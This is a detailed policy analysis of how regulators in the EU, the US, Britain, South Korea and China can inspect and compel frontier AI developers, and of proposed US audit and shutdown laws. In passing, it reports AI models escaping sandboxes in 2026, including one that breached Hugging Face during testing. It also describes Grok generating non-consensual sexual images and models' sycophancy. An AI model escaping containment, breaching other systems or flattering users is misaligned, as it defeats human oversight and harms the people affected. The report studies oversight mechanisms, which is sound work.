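The penalties also make it harder for a company to keep refusing. Under Article 75c, the office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover or income for each day that it refuses to submit to an inspection or answer a binding request. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million for each day of refusal. At that rate, the penalties would match a fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days and then keep growing. If the office finds a breach, it can also charge the company the full cost of its work on the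 case.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Written information | Binding request | Voluntary "simple request" or binding decision |
| Technical access | Can include weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access | Access to the system, with explanations; documentation, datasets and, under conditions, source code |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
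| Questioning staff in person | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order to preserve records | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for obstruction | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or €15 million for defying an order; 1% or €7.5 million for false information |
| Daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover or income |

The provisions on models give officials no power to enter premises. Article 92 grants access to a model by technical means, though "access to the infrastructure" that hosts it could sound like a visit to a data centre. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation has any of the rules on judges, police and seals that accompany the entry power in Article 75a. Articles 91 and 93 do not mention premises, and Article 101 sets no fine for keeping officials out of a building.

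This division matters because the Act's main safety duties for frontier developers apply to models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to protect the models from theft. Far fewer duties apply to a chatbot as a system. It must follow the transparency rules and avoid prohibited practices, such as producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The stricter rules for "high-risk" systems will not start before December 2027, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that agents are not necessarily high-risk. The office can therefore enter a developer's premises to check compliance with the system duties, but must check compliance with the model duties from outside.

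### Can evidence about a system count against the model?

Suppose officials visit a developer's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot labels synthetic images properly. On a shared drive they find a memo saying the company left a dangerous test result out of its report on the underlying model. Can the Commission use the memo to fine the company as the model's provider?

The wording of Article 75a favours the Commission. Officials may use the information they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the Omnibus, support the same reading. They say that information may pass between cases under the AI Act and cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. Parliament and the Council evidently considered how evidence might be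 shared between cases, and they wrote no similar rule for sharing it within the AI Act.

The company would point out that the inspection power serves the office's tasks concerning systems, and that the office had to state the visit's subject and purpose beforehand. If officials could collect evidence about models whenever they inspected a chatbot, they would gain a power to enter premises to investigate models, which the legislature never granted. The recitals also forbid the office to get around the limits on one power by relying on a related one. That warning concerns the general powers of product regulators, but a court might apply the same reasoning here, especially as European judges already restrict what officials may look for on business premises.

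Officials could probably act on the memo if they came across it during a genuine check of the chatbot, but not if they used the chatbot as an excuse to search for it. The office could also request the memo from the company under Article 91, which would be safer. The company would then have to produce it or risk a fine, and would know that officials had already seen a copy.

### What is entry worth when the laboratory is in California?

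The European Commission explains that the rules on models apply to any provider that puts one on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The power to enter premises, however, stops at the EU's borders. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in the United States, so European officials cannot enter the rooms where engineers configure sandboxes, and European police cannot force entry.

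Both companies have offices in Dublin, where inspectors might find contracts, complaints and correspondence with headquarters. Staff there are more likely to work in sales, law or policy than on training models, but some of their computers may connect to servers in California. Article 75a lets officials examine data "irrespective of the medium" that holds it, and of the powers in the article, only the power to enter premises mentions the Union. Officials could therefore argue that they may examine anything an employee can open from a desk in Dublin. A company could respond by blocking its European staff's access to sensitive systems, and it might already have done so to prevent theft.

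Article 75a also allows remote inspections, and daily penalties may be more useful than the police for enforcing them. The office could order a company to give officials in Brussels access to records held in California, then penalize it for each day it refused. The company would have to weigh those penalties against the secrets it wanted to protect and its legal obligations at home.

Physical entry is much more useful against a developer in Europe. Mistral, which has its headquarters in Paris, builds a chatbot on its own models, so inspectors could visit the people who make both. The EU's most intrusive power therefore affects companies based in the EU most, although the models that escaped in the summer of 2026 came from American companies.

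### What national authorities do

National authorities supervise most AI systems outside the AI Office's remit, such as a recruitment tool that a small company builds on someone else's model. This division can create overlaps when agents share a model. For example, the AI Office might supervise OpenAI's own agent while a German authority supervises a German software company's agent that runs on the same OpenAI model. If both agents delete files without permission, two regulators will be investigating what may be a single fault in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such overlaps could delay intervention.

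National authorities act as the AI Office's local partners for the systems it supervises. They can carry out an inspection on its behalf or ask it to look into a suspected breach. The Office must respond to such a request within four months, saying whether it will act. A paper from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, compares this assistance to the help national officials give the Commission with on-site investigations under competition law.

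Ireland matters more than most countries because so many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, which the Irish parliament (the Oireachtas) passed in July, creates a national AI office called Oifig IS na hÉireann. This office coordinates the country's existing regulators, supports their joint investigations and helps them find technical expertise. The inspectors work for those regulators, which appoint them as "authorised officers" to enforce the rules. The office is independent in its functions, but it must take account of government policy, and a minister can give it directions.

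The Irish law also separates investigation from punishment more clearly than the EU's procedure does. An Irish regulator refers a suspected breach to an independent adjudicator, and the High Court must confirm the adjudicator's decision before it takes effect. The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine in its own cases, and a company that disagrees must then go to the Court of Justice. Each part of the Irish law comes into force only when a minister appoints a date for it.

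### Older models and unfinished rules

Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers few of the models that worry officials most, because Mythos and the other leading models of 2026 all came out later. It matters more for older models with published weights, which other companies may go on using for years. Even a recall order could do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

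The procedure for fining companies over AI systems is not yet complete. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a ten-page draft to accompany Articles 75c and 75d. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft in detail. The draft resembles the rules for models. Companies would see the file only through outside advisers, and any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a total of ten years.

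The public could comment on the draft until 9 November. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, broadly supported the draft but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. Protecting third parties could affect how much evidence the office receives, because a developer's customers and suppliers may withhold information if they expect the developer to learn what they said.

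The Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of 2026. The institute still called them a draft on 19 November, and no final version had appeared by early December. Until one appears, the office can inspect a system and fine its provider under the Act, but the Act does not specify which steps restart the five-year period.

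## What can be compelled under other laws and in other countries?

Officials demanded documents from AI developers for years before the AI Act's enforcement powers began in August 2026. They used laws on advertising, personal data, online platforms and crime, most of which predate ChatGPT. Officials can use such laws to investigate a company in depth, but only if the investigation starts with something the law covers, such as a misleading statement or someone's personal data.

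### Consumer protection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can send a company a civil investigative demand under section 20 of the FTC Act. The agency must have reason to believe that the company may hold information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, but it does not have to show that such a practice took place. The demand can cover documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance.

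In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a demand of this kind to find out whether the company had mishandled personal data or harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the questions also covered how OpenAI developed and trained its models and assessed their risks. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that the agency also asked for every advertisement and public statement about what the products could do, and any research into what consumers understood about them. FTC lawyers can use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

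If a developer advertised its agents by claiming that their sandbox is escape-proof, the FTC could use the same method to demand the test results and incident reports behind the claim, even though no customer ever uses the sandbox. The FTC would have to argue that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, which is easier to show for a sales brochure than for a technical blog post. The OpenAI investigation offers little guidance on how far the FTC could get, because it appears to have led to no public charge or settlement.

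Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports on their business and conduct without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* describes it as a power for broad studies not tied to a specific enforcement case. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–0 to use it on chatbots that act as companions, as the FTC (2025) announced. The FTC sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. It asked how they tested for harm before and after release, and what they did with personal information from conversations. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) set a 45-day deadline.

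The companies write these reports themselves, so officials get written answers but do not inspect the systems directly. The penalty for filing late is also small. It began at $100 a day and is still below $1,000 a day after adjustments for inflation, although the FTC can also ask a court to order the company to file. In the resolution behind the inquiry, the FTC (2025) directed staff to use any compulsory power the agency has, so they could follow a poor report with a demand for documents. An earlier study, of cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, took a year to produce a staff report. The study of companion chatbots does not appear to have produced one yet.

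State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI, as Condon reported for the Associated Press. New York's attorney general, who served the subpoena, asked for internal documents on advertising, the safety of minors and "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Questions about sycophancy soon lead to questions about training, because a company explaining why its model flatters people has to explain how it rewarded the model's answers.

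According to Libnanews' *Grok* (2026), Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies that develop Grok on 23 November 2026, alleging that the defendants had presented Grok as safe when it produced sexualised images of people without their consent. No court has ruled on the claims. If judges let the cases proceed, the states can use discovery, the stage before an American trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Discovery can go deeper than most regulators' requests, but it can take years, and many companies settle before it is complete.

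### How OpenAI's Italian case moved to Ireland

Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a national data protection authority order a company to provide any information it needs for its work. The authority can also carry out audits and, subject to procedural law, enter premises and examine the equipment that processes data. It does not have to suspect a breach, but the case must concern personal data. A company that denies access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, a developer that refuses access to a model risks a lower percentage, 3%.

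Training data usually contains a lot of personal information, so data protection authorities can ask about training before a product causes harm. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had gathered for training since May.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI earlier and with less success. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so any national authority could act against it. The Garante issued an emergency ban, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month while it added privacy notices and an age check. After a long investigation, the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal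 data "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024.

By then, however, the Irish authority had become OpenAI's lead data protection regulator in the EU. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority where a company has its main establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised it as the company's EU establishment. The Garante sent the Irish authority its documents on continuing breaches but kept the case about those that had ended before February 2024.

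The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled the whole decision a year later. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court reasoned that if a company gains a main establishment in another country while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority unless a final decision has already been made. The court rejected the Garante's distinction between past and continuing breaches, because officials would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing which authority had the right to decide it.

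The judges did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish authority can still take up the allegations. But a developer without an EU base now knows that it can take an investigation away from the officials who started it by opening an office in another member state. PPC Land (2026) calls this a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. However, one authority with the whole file may ask better questions than several authorities with a part each, and other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to the Irish authority. National authorities can also still take urgent temporary measures. In Italy, the emergency ban led to changes in ChatGPT sooner than the fine could have.

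### Grok and the rules for online platforms

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok undressed people in photographs when users of X asked it to. Virginia's complaint cites an estimate by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images showed children.

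The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. Under Article 69, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, the European Commission can inspect operators' premises, copy records and question staff. It can also require them to give access to their IT systems and algorithms and explain how they work. The Commission can use these powers on other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, which could include a separate developer that supplies a platform's AI model.

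In January 2026, before opening an investigation, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. It opened an investigation on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) said officials would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it had submitted the special report that the DSA requires before such a major change. The announcement did not mention an inspection.

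The case was still undecided on 3 December, four weeks before the order to keep documents was due to expire. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then mentioned Grok. An official who started from those reports would have had no reason to ask about it. She argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because it is either part of X or a "related system", which the DSA also covers. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which an inspector could check quickly by asking for a staff list.

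What counts as a related system also matters to OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties, according to EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. Even if it is not one, they argue, OpenAI's risk assessment should cover the model's design and training data, because both affect the information users receive.

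If they are right, officials could use the DSA to enter OpenAI's Dublin office, which the AI Act's rules on models do not allow, and ask how the company trained the model behind ChatGPT. They would still have to connect every question to a risk that the service creates for the public. They could not use the DSA to investigate a model that OpenAI used only for its own research.

### The search of X's Paris office

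Police with a search warrant can seize material that a regulator has to request. In a French preliminary investigation, police need either the occupier's consent or a judge's authorisation to search premises, and a judge can authorise a search only for offences that carry at least three years in prison. During a search, they may also read data stored elsewhere if it is accessible from a computer on the premises, subject to international agreements when the data is abroad.

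Paris prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025 after complaints that its algorithms were biased. That July they requested access to X's recommendation engine and to data on users' posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls X, denied the accusations and called the investigation politically motivated. Prosecutors later widened the investigation to cover Holocaust denial by Grok and, in January 2026, sexual deepfakes. PBS News' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) reported that police searched X's Paris office on 3 February.

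The suspected offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of children, so it matters what managers knew and intended. Prosecutors say experts they consulted believe safeguards could have prevented the images, according to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026). WTOP News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that prosecutors also suspect someone deliberately provoked the scandal to raise the value of X and xAI. Logs of Grok's answers could not settle either matter, so investigators would need internal messages, records of decisions about safeguards, and testimony.

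Paris prosecutors invited Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and neither came. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place both people and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. If the suspects ignore a summons for that purpose, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation (The Straits Times, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*). In late August the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*).

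The investigators may also lack American help. According to Fortune (2026), Musk welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to assist them. French police can search an office in Paris without that help, but would struggle to obtain the company's records or witnesses in the United States.

### Subpoenas from Congress

US congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, without suspecting a breach. A committee's inquiry must fall within the authority its chamber has given it and serve a legislative purpose, meaning it concerns a subject on which Congress could pass a law. How developers train models, use them internally and handle accidents would all qualify, though the Constitution sets further limits.

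Enforcing a congressional subpoena takes longer than issuing one. A witness who refuses to comply commits a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can instead ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so a company may benefit considerably from the delay that litigation causes.

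The majority party controls most subpoenas, and Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Incoming chairs and other lawmakers have promised to examine AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a committee could demand internal reports and messages on that subject.

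It is not clear who would do this work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Without a special panel, several committees could send overlapping demands to the same developer. Few committees employ people who can interpret a training log. A company also cannot rely on them to keep its secrets, because members of Congress may publish what they receive. Committees are better placed to make an executive explain a decision publicly under oath.

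### Britain, South Korea and China

In Britain, expertise in testing AI models and legal powers to investigate their developers belong to different bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand one. The Information Commissioner can compel answers under the Data Protection Act 2018 and, through an "assessment notice" under section 146, enter premises and watch how a company processes data. By February 2026 the Commissioner had opened formal investigations into how X and xAI handled personal data in developing and deploying Grok, PBS News reported. The institute could test Grok's behaviour far more thoroughly than the Commissioner could, but only if xAI agreed.

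Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science ministry to open a fact-finding investigation if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. The ministry can demand materials and send officials into a company's offices to examine books and documents. Officials can check compliance with duties including those in Article 32, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

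The penalties are much weaker than the power of entry. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry also said it would not impose fines for at least a year and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. No investigation of a model developer under Article 40 appears to have been made public. South Korea's privacy regulator acted sooner under an older law. In February 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suspended new downloads of its app in the country on the regulator's advice. Two months later the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

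China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Verma and colleagues describe China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI as centralised rules focused on national security. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service, and the provider must then explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithm, and provide technical help.

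Hundreds of services have completed the filing, so Chinese developers deal with these rules routinely. Officials publish lists of the services but say little about what they examined, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the checks are. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, including political content, and a model can pass it without anyone testing whether it would escape from a sandbox. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

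### Which powers reach a model that nobody sells?

| Power | What officials need first | Training | Purely internal use | Use on a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | If relevant to the practice | If relevant to the practice | OpenAI, 2023; no known outcome |
| FTC section 6(b) order | A company whose business affects commerce | Yes, through written reports | Yes, through written reports | OpenAI, xAI and others, 2025 |
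| GDPR Article 58 | Personal data | If it uses personal data | If it uses personal data | OpenAI in Italy; fine annulled |
| DSA Article 69 | A very large platform or search engine | If it affects the service's risks | No | No known inspection; Grok case against X undecided |
| French criminal search | A suspected offence | As evidence | As evidence | X's Paris office, 2026 |
| Congressional subpoena | A legislative purpose | Yes | Yes | Lawmakers promise AI inquiries from 2027 |
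| UK AI Security Institute | The developer's consent | As agreed | As agreed | Regular testing |
| South Korea, Article 40 | A suspected breach or a complaint | For the largest systems | Unclear | None known |
| China, Articles 17 and 19 | A service offered to the public | Yes | No | Routine filings; little is public about inspections |

If a developer in California trained a model on data with no personal details and used it only to write the company's own code, the DSA and China's rules would not apply, because the company would not be offering a service to the public. Data protection authorities would have no personal data to ask about. The FTC could send a civil investigative demand if the company had misled customers about how it controls such models. The FTC could also order a special report under section 6(b), and Congress could subpoena documents and executives, without either having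 to identify a customer or victim first.

The broadest American powers over the company therefore let officials obtain papers and testimony, but not enter the building or run the model. The DSA allows entry only if a large online service is involved, and the GDPR only if personal data is. Police can also enter, but only if they suspect a crime. They might have grounds to if the model escaped and broke into another company's computers, since unauthorised access is a crime in most countries. But prosecutors would usually have to show that a person intended the break-in, and a developer whose model escaped by accident could argue that nobody did.

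## Why do American plans rely on private auditors?

No American official has a general power to inspect a frontier developer, and most of the plans now before Congress would not create one. They would make the developer hire a private firm to examine it and send the findings to the government. The plans rely on private firms partly because the government's own testers work only when developers invite them, and partly because developers fear what a single powerful agency might do to them.

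### What officials can get today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the earliest agreements in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has an agreement too. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the Center, so its legal basis is also weak.

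President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 extended this voluntary approach. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, agencies must develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework to require a licence or permission for new models.

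Three states have passed binding laws, but these mostly require developers to produce documents and reports. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois will require annual audits by independent firms from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. None of the three laws appears to let officials enter a laboratory or test a model. Officials in California therefore learn that a model has escaped only if the developer notices and considers the escape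 serious enough to report.

California is also moving towards private checks. It has passed one law setting up a framework for independent verification organizations and another creating a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

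The federal government has asked for auditors without passing a law. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may at first have little to check against except each company's own rules. A company that misses the deadline would not break the law, though the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

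### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed federal plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as companies grow:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
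|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan; commission an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed independent verification organization |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and license the verification organizations. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a small company found a way to train a dangerous model cheaply, only Congress could bring it into the stricter tiers.

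The annual auditor would check whether a developer followed its safety plan, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's model is safe enough. If the plan promises one test of the developer's sandbox a year, using simple attacks, an auditor who confirms that the test took place would report that the developer followed its plan. A verifier would have to judge whether such a test is good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Verifiers would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of mass deaths, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

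Verifiers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says they would have this access "at any time", but the bill provides only for "timely access upon request", so it does not guarantee surprise visits. A developer could impose security rules on a verifier only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. It could set stricter rules for the annual auditor, including restrictions on note-taking and copying.

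At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier clean report, the verifier would have to say so within seven days. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

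A developer that refused a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendation, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. Verifiers could lose their licence for poor work, but the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

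### What officials could check for themselves

The FRONTIER Act would give officials no power to enter a developer's premises, question its staff or test its models. The Under Secretary would receive incident reports and, usually every three months, a summary of the risks from each large developer's internal use of its models. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could each demand a verifier's unredacted report and the materials behind it. Officials could learn a good deal from those materials, which might include test transcripts and copies of internal records, but the verifier would already have decided which records to request and which tests to run.

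Officials would know less about developers in the middle tier. The bill gives officials a redacted copy of the auditor's annual report, but another clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would need to settle which clause prevails.

The bill would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's finding they doubted, but a private verifier would carry out that assessment too. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model and demand its weights.

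Employees could tell officials where to look. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. This slightly overstates the problem, since any member of the public could confidentially report a serious incident to the Under Secretary. But the bill omits the job protections that Obernolte and Trahan had included in their June draft, the Great American AI Act, so employees could speak up but "just can't keep their job afterward", as *Congress moves at tech pace* puts it.

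### Who could stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within another 30. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding of danger.

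Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding required for a final order. The bill gives officials no access to the model for this assessment, so they would have to use the verifier's evidence or ask for help from the developer whose model they were trying to shut down.

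Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make a model harder to stop. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Government lawyers would therefore need strong evidence of their own, yet the draft relies on private evaluators to gather it.

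Those evaluators would only have to register with the department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not require a license, so evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim also sees improvements over the FRONTIER Act in the draft, including provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

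After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a tougher plan. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the plan would let the government block unsafe models and would place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies.

### Rival plans in the House

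One House bill would have government staff examine models directly. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

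His bill would give officials much more direct evidence than the FRONTIER Act, but over a narrower range. The NSA would see a model shortly before release and might learn little about how the developer had used it internally over the previous six months.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered that breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report a loss of control has no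 such exception for tests.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third plan, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would combine safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy said the act would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

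They also want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports under the federal law and sue developers that broke it. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but the text of that version had still not appeared a week later.

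None of these plans has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

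### The case for private auditors

Most people who know how to examine a frontier model work for developers or a few private research groups. A private verifier could hire them at salaries that civil service pay scales rarely allow. It could also start sooner than a new inspectorate, which would have to recruit, find secure offices and build its own testing tools.

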